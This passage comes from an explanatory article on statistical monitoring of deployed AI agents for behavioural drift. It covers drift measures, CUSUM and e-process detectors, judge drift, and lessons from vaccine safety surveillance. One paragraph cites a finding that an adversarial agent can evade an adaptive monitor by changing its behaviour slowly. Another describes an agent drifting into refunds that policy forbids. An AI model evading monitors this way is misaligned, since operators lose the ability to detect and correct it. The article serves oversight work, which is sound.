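| Passes the case to an employee | 10% | 30% |
| Pays the refund | 10% | 10% |

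The **difference in rates** is the current rate of one action minus its rate at release. For paid refunds, it is 10% − 10% = 0. It is easy to interpret but misses changes in other actions and changes that cancel out, as when the agent stops refunding lamps and starts refunding coats.

**Total variation distance** compares all the actions at once. If P is the share of each action at release and Q its share now, then

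TV = ½ × sum of |Q − P| = ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2

At least 20% of the answers must have changed. But the distance would be the same if the agent had started paying refunds instead of asking an employee, which would be much worse. The distance also can't be negative, so chance differences raise it on average. With 100 answers in each sample, two tests of the unchanged release-day agent would differ by about 0.06 on average.

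**Kullback–Leibler divergence** gives more weight to actions that were rare at release:

KL = sum of Q × ln(Q ÷ P) = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(1) ≈ 0.16

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.12, so the shop has to state which one is the baseline. If the agent even once takes an action it never took at release, the divergence is infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small amount to every category, but the result then depends on how much they add. Like total variation, this measure does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

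**Distance between text embeddings** applies to whole replies. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of the distance between vectors a and b is

distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine distance between a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, though vectors used in practice have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Comparing the vectors of two answers can reveal changes that nobody thought to list as categories. However, "we can refund you" and "we cannot refund you" may have only a small distance between them, while a harmless change of tone may produce a large one.

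The choice of measure can affect the conclusion. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared models' answers with people's and found only a weak correlation between two common measures, Kullback–Leibler divergence and mean-squared distance. The shop should therefore choose its measure before it sees the results. The rate of a clearly defined violation is usually the best main measure, and total variation can help catch changes the shop did not expect.

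### Composite scores and the Agent Stability Index

An operator that tracks many measures may want to combine them into one number. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index (ASI) for systems in which several agents cooperate. It combines 12 measures in four groups, each on a scale where 1 means perfect stability:

ASI = 0.30 × C + 0.25 × T + 0.25 × I + 0.20 × B

C stands for consistency of responses, T for patterns of tool use and I for coordination between agents. B stands for behavioural boundaries, which cover the length of answers, new kinds of error and how often a person has to intervene. The index signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

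If B fell from 1 to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80, which would not trigger an alarm. Rath calls the rate of human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, but that rate is one of three measures in B and accounts for less than 7% of the index.

Gains in some groups can completely hide a decline in another. Suppose all four groups start at 0.80 and B then falls to 0.40, which lowers the index by 0.08. If C rises to 0.95 and T to 0.94, they add 0.045 and 0.035, which returns the index to 0.80. Similarly, the shop's agent could settle into refunding everyone, and it would look very stable because it would give uniform answers and call the same tool every time. An average of several values can also hide a decline, since better protection of privacy could offset a loss of honesty. The shop should set a separate limit for each value and investigate when any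 value crosses its limit.

Rath uses only the first 20 interactions as the baseline. An agent that makes two errors in 20 interactions could have a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, in which the success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and don't show how often deployed agents drift or whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold.

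### Tracking many values at once

Setting a separate limit for each value makes a false alarm more likely, because each limit adds another test. Suppose the shop tracks 20 values, none of which has changed, and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and repeating the tests every week raises it further.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of values. With 20 values, the shop would test each at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of testing at or below 5%, however the values are related. But detecting a rise from 2% to 5% with the same power would then take about 1,110 independent probes at each checkpoint instead of 585.

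The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the values it flags. It uses p-values, which give the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The shop ranks the p-values of its m values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

It then flags the value at that rank and every value with a smaller p-value. Suppose the shop tracks ten values. The four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, and the rest are above 0.08. The limits for the first four ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni would flag only the one at 0.001.

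Trhlik and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when they compared 50 outcomes across settings, so their many significant changes in rank are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. It may fail when each choice favors one value at the expense of another, and Bonferroni is safer there. The shop can also decide in advance to test its most serious risk, such as leaking customers' addresses, separately at the 5% level, so that correcting for the other 19 values does not make that test less sensitive.

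### When the judge changes

A change in the judge can look like drift in many values at once. To detect such a change, the shop can keep the agent's old answers and score them again. An old answer doesn't change, so if its score shifts by more than the judge's usual variation, the judge has changed.

Suppose the original judge found violations in 4% of the release-day answers, and the current judge finds them in 16% of today's answers. The shop gives the release-day answers to the current judge, which finds violations in 9% of them. By the current judge's standard, the agent's violation rate has risen by 7 percentage points. The other 5 points of the apparent 12-point rise come from the change of judge. This works even if the supplier has withdrawn the original model, because the shop needs only the old answers.

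The archive should include the agent's replies, its tool calls and the policy in force at the time. The shop should mix old and new answers and remove the dates, so that an answer's age cannot affect the judge's score. It should also have the judge score some answers several times to measure how much its scores vary by chance.

A judge may score old answers exactly as before and still make more mistakes on new ones, because the agent now writes differently. For example, the judge that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used wrongly flagged safe answers more often when the agent had a memory. Human raters should therefore score a sample of both old and new answers.

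The choice of judge affects the results even if the judge never changes. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scorers with human labels on 200 free-text answers and found that some scorers matched the labels better than others. It concludes that the evidence does not support a single value profile that is independent of the scorer. The study also found that all 17 eligible model configurations tended to prefer their own earlier answer to alternatives that the researchers supplied. This is a reason not to use the agent's own model as its judge, since it might favour answers like its own. If the shop has to replace its judge, it can have both judges score the same archive and several weeks of new answers before it retires the old one.

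## Detecting the moment of change

The calculations so far cover a single comparison of two checkpoints. A team that tests its agent every week repeats the comparison, and each test can raise a false alarm. If the agent never changes and the weekly results are independent, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm once every 20 weeks on average. The chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

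In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a judge model repeatedly rescore answers that people had already rated. After each new score, Li ran an ordinary significance test on the most recent scores. In runs where the judge never changed, the test still raised an alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. In runs where the judge did change, the alarm came before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

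A stricter significance level makes false alarms rarer, but the shop misses modest declines because each weekly test leaves out the results of earlier weeks. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that the first factory quality-control charts compared each measurement with fixed limits and were slow to reveal small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead.

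### Page's cumulative sum

A detector's false-alarm horizon is the average number of probes before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number of probes between a real change and the alarm. A more sensitive detector has a shorter delay but also a shorter horizon.

Page's method, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", needs two failure rates: the normal rate p₀ and a worse rate p₁ that the operator wants to detect. It has four steps:

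1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After a failed probe, add ln(p₁ ÷ p₀). After a passed probe, add ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)), which is negative.
3. If the sum has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

Suppose the shop's agent normally fails 2% of canary tasks, and the shop wants to know if the rate rises to 10%. A failure is five times as likely at 10% as at 2%, so each failure adds ln 5, or about 1.61, to the sum. A pass is slightly less likely at 10%, so each pass subtracts about 0.085. On average, the sum falls by 0.051 per task at the normal rate, so it stays near zero, and rises by 0.084 per task at 10%.

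Without the floor at zero, good results would push the sum far below zero and delay detection of a later change. At 20 probes a day, the sum would be near −103 after 100 normal days, and an agent that then started failing 10% of probes would need about 60 days just to bring it back to zero.

A threshold of ln(A) guarantees a false-alarm horizon of at least A probes. For a horizon of 10,000 probes, or 500 days at 20 a day, the threshold is 9.21. The usual first-order formula for the delay divides this by the average rise per probe after the change:

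delay ≈ ln(A) ÷ [p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))] = 9.21 ÷ 0.0843 ≈ 109 probes

That is between five and six days. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two failure rates. The formula uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long adds only about 27 probes to the delay.

When failures are rare, the formula gives a higher threshold than necessary. In this example, an exact calculation shows that a threshold of 9.21 gives a horizon of more than 300,000 probes. A threshold of about 5.8 is enough for a horizon of 10,000, and it cuts the average delay to about 63 probes, or just over three days. Operators can find such a threshold by simulating an unchanged agent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set the thresholds of five detectors in a similar way, choosing the most sensitive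 setting that kept false alarms within a limit on data without drift. It did not use data with drift to choose the settings. Doing so would have made the detectors look better than they were.

### Lorden's and Moustakides's results

No detector is the fastest for every possible time of change. One that always raises an alarm at probe 500 is unbeatable if the agent changes at probe 499. The mathematician Gary Lorden therefore compared detectors with at least a given false-alarm horizon by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay under the least favourable time of change and the least favourable results before it. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on his work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the best possible as the horizon grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal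 by this standard, not only in the limit.

Both results assume that the probes are independent, the change is sudden, and the operator knows the failure rates before and after it. The shop can estimate the old rate but rarely knows the new one.

### Estimating when the change began

CUSUM also estimates when the change began. Here is a week of invented data, with 20 probes a day and a threshold of 5.8.

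| Day | Failed probes | Sum at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.27 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.96 |
| 6 | 2 of the first 14 | 6.16 (alarm) |

The alarm came on day 6. The sum was last zero on day 3, after the seventh probe, so Page's estimate puts the start of the change at the eighth, which the agent failed. From that probe to the alarm, the agent failed 7 of 67 probes, about 10%. The shop would first check the lessons and prompt edits from around day 3.

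The last zero gives only a rough estimate of when the change happened. An unlucky failure shortly before the real change can keep the sum above zero, which makes the estimate too early. In *A decision theoretic approach to change point estimation*, Emura and Ho (2016) simulated a factory with a normal defect rate of 10% and a CUSUM designed to detect 13%. When the new rate was 13%, the last zero was close to the true time on average. When the new rate was higher, the last zero came too early. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the starting point that best fits the results, came slightly too late. Emura and Ho therefore combine the two, giving the last zero more weight when the new rate appears close to the one the CUSUM was designed to detect.

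The shop would do better to search a range of dates. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) shows how to calculate such a range after an alarm from any detector. Their method tests each possible date against the data and keeps those it cannot reject. A 95% range contains the true date in at least 95% of cases where the alarm followed a real change. They also prove that no method can guarantee this for all alarms if the detector has a finite false-alarm horizon, because a false alarm may come before any change. Their most general version requires the operator to know how results were distributed before the change. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) removes that requirement.

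### Shiryaev–Roberts, Bayesian detection and e-processes

The Shiryaev–Roberts method uses the same evidence as CUSUM but combines it differently. CUSUM keeps the evidence for the single most suspicious starting point, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the evidence for all of them:

R_n = (1 + R_{n−1}) × L

L is the likelihood ratio for each probe, 5 after a failure and 0.918 after a pass. CUSUM adds the logarithms of these same ratios. The formula describes a gambler who receives one coin before every probe and bets everything on the agent having changed. If the failure rate is still 2%, the bets are fair, since 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, and the gambler's expected wealth after n probes is n coins. With the alarm set at 10,000 coins, a false alarm therefore takes at least 10,000 probes on average.

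Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the method's delay stays within a constant of the best possible under a criterion that averages over earlier results, rather than assuming the worst ones as Lorden's does. For most teams, choosing between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less than choosing the failure rates.

Bayesian online detection gives probabilities instead of a sum. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of results since the last change. With each new result, the run either grows by one or starts again from zero. The operator has to supply a hazard function, which *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes as how likely a change is after a run of a given length. An operator who runs 20 probes a day and expects one change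 in 50 days would set this to 1 in 1,000 per probe.

The output is easy to use, for example a 70% chance that the agent has changed in the last three days. But it depends on the hazard the shop chose, and the shop has little experience to base that choice on. If the assumptions are wrong, raising an alarm whenever the probability passes 95% doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm horizon, so the shop should check the horizon by simulation.

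An e-process measures evidence of change and, unlike the repeated weekly test, stays valid however often the operator checks it. It starts at 1 and is never negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the operator chooses to stop, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the operator checks it after every probe.

One way to build an e-process is to multiply by the following factor after each probe:

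e = 1 + λ × (x − m)

Here x is the probe's score, from 0 for a clean pass to 1 for a failure, m is the highest acceptable average score, and λ is the size of the bet. The shop must fix λ before it sees the score. With m = 0.02 and λ = 4.08, the factor is 5 after a failure and 0.918 after a pass, as in Shiryaev–Roberts. The formula also works when a judge gives partial scores such as 0.3, and the shop does not need to know how those scores are distributed.

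In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) turn e-processes into change detectors by starting a new one at every observation and adding them together. Here too, raising an alarm when the total reaches 10,000 gives a false-alarm horizon of at least 10,000 observations. They tested this on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average margin of −1 point or worse as the old state, and assumed only that no game ended with a margin above 80 points. With a false-alarm horizon of 1,000 games, the detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

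A team could instead limit the chance of ever having a false alarm. Shin and colleagues show that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so an agent that goes wrong in its third year would take longer to catch than one that goes wrong in its first month. For an agent deployed indefinitely, a false-alarm horizon is usually more practical, and its best length depends on the consequences of a false alarm.

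Li compared an e-process with Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, on the same stream of judge scores. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When the supplier's newer model, a slightly more lenient judge, replaced the old one, the e-process detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other, compared with 8% and 40% for Page–Hinkley. This does not contradict Moustakides's theorem, because the size of the change was unknown and the e-process adjusted its bets based on earlier scores.

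### An unknown new rate

The shop's CUSUM is tuned to a failure rate of 10%. If the real rate rises only to 5%, the increases from failures and the decreases from passes almost exactly cancel, and the sum crosses the threshold only by chance. At a threshold of 5.8, the exact calculation gives a delay of about 290 probes, or two weeks, compared with about 63 probes when the rate rises to 10%.

If the shop retunes the CUSUM to 5% and keeps the horizon at 10,000, the CUSUM detects a rise to 5% in about 240 probes and a rise to 10% in about 70. The retuned version is therefore much safer to use, and it takes only seven more probes than the original to detect the rise to 10%. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a CUSUM tuned to the smallest change that matters has, to a first approximation, the best worst-case delay over all larger changes.

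Another solution is for the shop to run several e-detectors, tuned to failure rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and average them. Shin and colleagues show that the average is also an e-detector, so the same threshold still applies. The shop can also base its bets on a running estimate of the current failure rate, as long as the estimate uses only earlier probes. In Bayesian detection, the operator states in advance how probable each new rate is.

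The normal rate, p₀, is uncertain too. If the shop sets it at 2% but the unchanged agent fails 3% of probes, false alarms will come much sooner than planned. Setting p₀ slightly above the release-day estimate guards against this but somewhat delays the detection of real changes. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) develops detectors for cases where the operator cannot say in advance which distributions count as normal and which as changed.

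### Dependent answers

When one cause produces several failures, all four methods can raise an alarm too early. Suppose four of the day's probes are versions of the same complaint about a lamp, and the agent fails all four for the same reason. The four failures add 6.4 to the sum, enough for an alarm, although they amount to one piece of evidence.

CUSUM can use dependent data if the operator knows how each result depends on earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee cite an extension by Tze Leung Lai that has close to the shortest possible detection delay for such data when the horizon is long. Xie suggests that monitors of language models should look for changes in how results depend on earlier ones. Standard Bayesian online detection assumes that results between changes are independent.

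The guarantee of e-detectors holds even when probe results are not independent, as long as the expected score of each probe, given everything before it, stays at or below the acceptable average. The lamp complaints still break this condition, because after one of them fails, the next is very likely to fail. The shop can largely avoid the problem by drawing each probe at random from a large pool, because the chance that an unchanged agent fails the next probe is then the pool's failure rate, whatever happened earlier. Random drawing also makes CUSUM more reliable.

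### Slow drift

CUSUM's theory assumes a sudden change, but the sum also responds to a gradual one. In the version tuned to 10%, it starts to climb once the failure rate passes about 5%. If the agent's failure rate rises slowly and settles at 4%, this CUSUM may run for a very long time without an alarm, which is another reason to tune it to a small change. An e-detector that tests against a fixed limit of 2% assumes no particular pattern of decline. A Bayesian detector that assumes a constant failure rate between changes tends to represent a slow decline as a series of small steps, and may give none of them a high probability.

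The greater danger is a baseline that moves with the agent. If the shop recalculates the normal failure rate from the previous month's results, a slow enough decline never looks abnormal. In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026, *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*) found that monitors need adjustable baselines when agents can learn from their environment, because fixed ones raise alarms about legitimate learning. They also found that an adversarial agent can evade an adjustable monitor by changing its behaviour slowly enough. They conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

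Most legitimate learning should not make the shop's agent break the refund policy more often. A fixed baseline is therefore reasonable for policy violations, even if the shop lets the baseline move for things like reply length.

### Vote counters in agent memories

Some agents already monitor their memories more simply, by counting votes. ExpeL, a system for learning from experience, gives each new lesson an importance score of 2, adds 1 for an upvote, subtracts 1 for a downvote and deletes the lesson when its score reaches zero. ACE, another such system, counts how often a lesson was helpful or harmful, and its code flags the lesson once the harmful count reaches the helpful count.

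Zhou and colleagues prove that such counters are equivalent to CUSUMs when they have an upper limit on confidence. Counting down from full confidence is the same as counting up from zero suspicion, adding a point for each failure and subtracting one for each success. The upper limit on confidence then acts as CUSUM's floor at zero. However, a counter that gives successes and failures equal weight is tuned to a specific size of change that nobody chose. If a good memory is right 95% of the time, the counter is the best detector for a memory that becomes wrong 95% of the time. Many memories go only partly out of date, and the counter is not the best detector for those.

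The theorem gives the detection delay for any counter of this kind as the false-alarm horizon A grows. This delay depends on which way the suspicion score moves on average after the change.

| Average movement after the change | Growth of the delay |
|---|---|
| Upwards | In proportion to ln A |
| None | In proportion to (ln A)² |
| Downwards | As a power of A |

If a memory's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, the score with equal votes still tends to fall after the change, because there are three successes for every failure. An alarm then requires an unlikely run of failures. The detection delay grows as A^0.373, where A is the false-alarm horizon, so a horizon ten times as long makes the delay about 2.4 times as long. The right weights for this change are about +7 for a failure and −1 for a success. With a false-alarm horizon of about 160,000 uses, detection takes 41 uses on average with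 these weights and about 230 with equal votes.

Counters without an upper limit are worse, because a memory that was right for months has built up credit, which keeps growing even when the memory's failure rate rises to 25%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that there is at least a 50% chance that a rule like ACE's never flags such a memory, and at least an 89% chance that one like ExpeL's never deletes it.

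They tested this on multi-step questions answered from a database of facts, which they edited during the test. Five open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, reused stored answers over streams of 200,000 queries. The researchers counted stale answers, which are stored answers that were right until the facts changed. Counters in the style of ExpeL and ACE gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the researchers' own method, though neither was notified of the edits. With Qwen3-8B, the counters gave about 950 stale answers per 10,000 queries and the new method gave 72.

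Better detection explains only part of the gap, since the new method also requires evidence that each memory is reliable before the agent uses it. To isolate the effect of detection, the researchers applied each rule to the same 156 stale memories. The two counters left 50% and 47% of them in use at the end, compared with 2% for a CUSUM with suitable weights. However, caution can lower accuracy when most old memories are still good. In a further test with real edits to Wikidata, where few answers changed, the counters gave three times as many stale answers as a version of the new method but were 3.5 percentage points more accurate overall.

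The study is about whether stored items are correct, not what an agent values, and it relies on a program that can check every answer exactly. A lesson such as "a refund settles complaints" could pass any such check. To use the method for values, the shop would have to count policy violations as failures. It could then keep a separate sum for each lesson about money and suspend a lesson when its sum reaches the threshold.

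### Choosing when to test

Detection delay is measured in probes, but customers experience it in days. If the shop needs 63 probes to detect a change, detection will take about three days at 20 probes a day and three weeks at 20 a week. The delay also depends on how the probes are grouped. A shop that runs 140 probes every Monday runs as many per week as one that runs 20 a day. It would almost certainly detect a rise to 10% on the first Monday afterwards, but if the agent changes on a Monday evening, nobody will know for a week. For a rise to 5%, which takes about 240 probes to detect, the two schedules are nearly equally fast.

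More frequent testing also brings false alarms closer together in time. A horizon of 10,000 probes lasts 500 days at 20 probes a day but 167 days at 60. If the shop runs separate sums for 20 values, each with that horizon, the first false alarm may come after about 500 probes per value. Adding ln 20, or about 3, to every threshold roughly restores the original horizon.

An adaptive agent may save more lessons in a sale week than in the previous month, so testing it only on calendar dates is not enough. Since the damage can depend on the number of lessons saved and come early, the shop could also test after the first 10, 20, 40 and 80 lessons, and then after every 50. The shop still needs a minimum number of probes each day, because a supplier can update a model without notice while the memory stays the same.

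When the date of a change is known, as with a model swap, one paired comparison is enough and the shop does not need a change detector. The comparison should ideally happen before customers use the new version, and it needs about 350 probes to detect a rise from 2% to 5%.

| When | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Every day | 20 probes drawn at random, added to the CUSUM |
| After 10, 20, 40 and 80 saved lessons, then every 50 | Another 20 random probes, added to the same sum |
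| Before a model swap, prompt edit or memory reorganisation goes live | The full paired comparison |

Tests after known events cannot replace the daily ones, because some changes go unannounced. Zhou and colleagues tried deleting memories whenever someone announced a change in the facts behind them. When the announcements covered only half the changes, the agent gave 325 stale answers per 10,000 queries. Adding a CUSUM to catch the unannounced changes reduced this to 28.

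The shop should not reset its sum to zero after every event. If it edits the prompt each week and resets the sum each time, a slow decline may never reach the threshold. Zhou and colleagues do restart their tests after a change, but those tests collect evidence that a memory deserves trust, and evidence from before the change may no longer apply. The shop's sum collects evidence of failure, and the shop should keep that evidence until it has found the cause or approved a new baseline.

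The schedule can also respond to results. A shop might run 20 probes on ordinary days and 60 once the sum passes half the threshold. The guarantee, measured in probes, still holds because the decision uses only past results. Li built a monitor on this principle, in which the expensive judge scored more answers as evidence of a decline accumulated. The monitor cost 21% to 28% as much as having that judge score every answer, but it took longer to detect a decline and did no better than a fixed budget on the faintest declines.

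The judge's scoring can also drift, so it needs its own schedule of checks. Li ran a second detector on the judge's scores for answers with fixed human ratings. In simulations where the judge had become harsher, the method wrongly attributed the change to the monitored system in 98 of 120 runs on the first dataset when the judge rescored one of these answers, from a set of 50, for every 20 new ones. This never happened on that dataset when the judge rescored one for every five new ones, from a set of 200. A team that tests its agent more often therefore has to check its judge more often too.

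## What monitoring of medicines and medical devices teaches

US researchers have run sequential tests much like these on new vaccines every week since 2005. Their experience shows how often an alarm reflects a real problem and how much work it takes to find out. This testing is part of post-market surveillance, the organised collection and analysis of safety data on a product already in use. An agent's operator can borrow much of this practice, although a vaccine, unlike an adaptive agent, does not change after approval.

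### Why trials miss rare and late harms

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, explain why trials before approval are not enough. A trial may include too few people to reveal a rare harm or end too soon to reveal a late one, and its participants may differ from the people who later use the product.

The trials behind the 2005 approval of MMRV, a vaccine that protects against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) in one injection, were too small to detect a slight rise in febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever). In those trials, 5,446 children aged 12 to 23 months received a first dose, according to the CDC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)* (2025), the minutes of a US public health committee. Later research found that MMRV causes about 4.3 more febrile seizures per 10,000 doses than separate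 injections on the same day. Among 5,446 children, that is about two extra seizures, too few to distinguish from chance. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children*, which pooled the results of trials, found no significant difference in seizures, while several studies of the vaccine in ordinary use found about twice the risk.

The trials did show that fever was more common after MMRV (21.5% of children) than after the separate injections (14.9%). Because fever can bring on seizures, the CDC and the manufacturer, Merck, started follow-up studies.

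A release test has the same limits. If the shop's agent gives away a customer's address in one case in 2,000, a test of 1,000 cases will miss the fault about 61% of the time. An agent that handles 800 cases a day will do so about once every two or three days. Harm from saved lessons always comes after the test, because that is when the agent saves them. But the shop can use the release test to decide what to watch, as the CDC did with fever. If the new agent offers small vouchers more often than employees do, without breaking any rule, its refunds are worth monitoring closely.

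### Voluntary reports and active monitoring

Passive surveillance relies on people to report harm. In the United States, patients, carers and others can send reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) lists its weaknesses: many events go unreported, some diagnoses are unconfirmed, and VAERS lacks both an unbiased comparison group and a denominator (the number of people vaccinated). Without a denominator, the number of reports can't show how common an event is among vaccinated people.

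The shop's complaints inbox has these weaknesses and a further bias. Customers may well complain when the agent refuses a valid claim, but they probably won't when it gives them money that the policy forbids. Complaints could therefore fall as the agent becomes too generous.

Voluntary reports can still reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, became available in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999, reports to VAERS suggested that it might cause intussusception, a serious bowel obstruction. Formal studies then found that the risk was more than 20 times normal in the 3 to 14 days after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the market.

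Active surveillance follows a defined population and counts both the people exposed and the harms. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the CDC and US health care organisations, covers millions of patients whose vaccinations and diagnoses are on record. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes how each site updates its counts of vaccinations and of a few preselected illnesses every week, divided by age and sex. The illnesses must be serious, clearly defined and plausible as effects of the vaccine, and passive surveillance must already have picked them up. "Seizure" qualifies, but "dizziness" is too vague and would produce false alarms. Calls to the shop's refund function are also clearly defined, but "unhelpful replies" is as vague a category as "dizziness".

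Both kinds of surveillance contributed when a new meningitis vaccine came into use in 2005. By that summer, VAERS had four reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. In the Datalink, Lieu and colleagues found no cases after about 120,000 doses and one in the comparison group. Davis credits the Datalink's early reports with reassuring federal agencies enough that vaccination continued. But the reassurance was limited, because at the normal rate of 1.4 cases per 100,000 people a year, the researchers would have expected only about 0.2 cases in the six weeks after that many doses. Finding none rules out an increase of more than about fifteenfold, but the risk could still have doubled.

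Active monitoring is not always faster than voluntary reporting. When Lieu and colleagues replayed the RotaShield data as if it had arrived weekly, the signal appeared in May 1999, about when the voluntary reports were attracting attention. The advantage of active monitoring is that it gives a rate and something to compare it with.

### The weekly test

The Datalink uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected without any extra risk, the test statistic is

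LLR = c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ) when c is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better the data fit the best estimate of an increased risk than no increase. A signal occurs when the LLR exceeds a critical value, which the researchers set so that the chance of any false alarm during the whole surveillance period is 5%. In the meningitis study, two patients had a low platelet count, compared with an expected 0.73, which gives an LLR of 0.74, well below the critical value of 2.86.

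With an earlier version of the test, researchers had to specify the size of the increase they were looking for. Davis explains that if a vaccine raised a risk by 20%, a test for a doubling could favour the conclusion that there was no increase. The shop's CUSUM had the same weakness when it was tuned to detect too large a change. The newer test instead estimates the increase from the data.

Kulldorff and Silva, in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015), report that all new childhood vaccines were by then under this kind of monitoring. They also show how to set the critical value when a signal requires a minimum number of cases or when monitoring starts late. A team that begins testing an agent a month after release would need the adjustment for a late start.

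Rare harms take longer to detect. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* simulated a surveillance system 10,000 times. The system most often detected an increase in febrile seizures two months after vaccination began. It most often detected an increase in the rarer Guillain-Barré syndrome after six months, and it missed that increase in 10% of simulations.

MaxSPRT suits a product whose risk is the same from the first dose, but not an agent that goes wrong later. Suppose the normal failure rate is 2% and the critical value is 4. On expected counts, maxSPRT detects an agent that fails 5% of probes from the first day after about 250 probes. If the agent fails at the normal rate for 5,000 probes and then at 5%, maxSPRT needs nearly 1,100 more probes to detect the change, because the earlier good results dilute the bad ones. A CUSUM tuned to this change needs about 240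 probes at the 5% rate in either case. The shop could run maxSPRT for the first weeks of a new version and a CUSUM throughout.

### From signal to action: the MMRV vaccine

*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) reports the first time researchers confirmed a harm signalled by real-time active monitoring of a vaccine. Researchers compared the number of seizures in the 42 days after MMRV vaccination with the number expected from children who had received the older measles vaccine. After about 43,000 doses, given between February 2006 and August 2007, the data suggested that the risk of seizures doubled 7 to 10 days after vaccination.

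The researchers then tested other explanations for the signal. Some seizures in the electronic records might have been coding errors, so analysts who did not know which vaccine each child had received read the medical charts. Of 451 cases with usable charts, 87% were febrile seizures, and the share was similar for both forms of vaccination, so coding errors could not explain the difference. At the largest site, the risk was not limited to particular manufacturing lots. To rule out lasting differences between children, another analysis compared when seizures occurred within the period after vaccination. It found nearly the same increase.

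By October 2008, the data covered 83,107 children who had received MMRV and 376,354 who had received separate injections. The risk of seizure during days 7 to 10 was 1.98 times as high after MMRV (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. The larger dataset included the doses that had caused the alarm, which can inflate an estimate, but a Merck-sponsored study in a different population also found a higher risk in the second week. As with its selected probes, the shop should confirm an alarm using only fresh results.

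In February 2008, before all this work was complete, the vaccine committee withdrew its preference for MMRV over separate injections. After further review in 2009, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose at ages 12 to 47 months unless a parent preferred MMRV, but generally still preferred MMRV for the second dose. The vaccine could stay in use because separate injections gave the same protection and the risk was confined to one group. An operator with an unconfirmed alarm could similarly have an employee approve refunds for a few days while the agent continued to answer questions about deliveries.

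### Nine false signals out of ten

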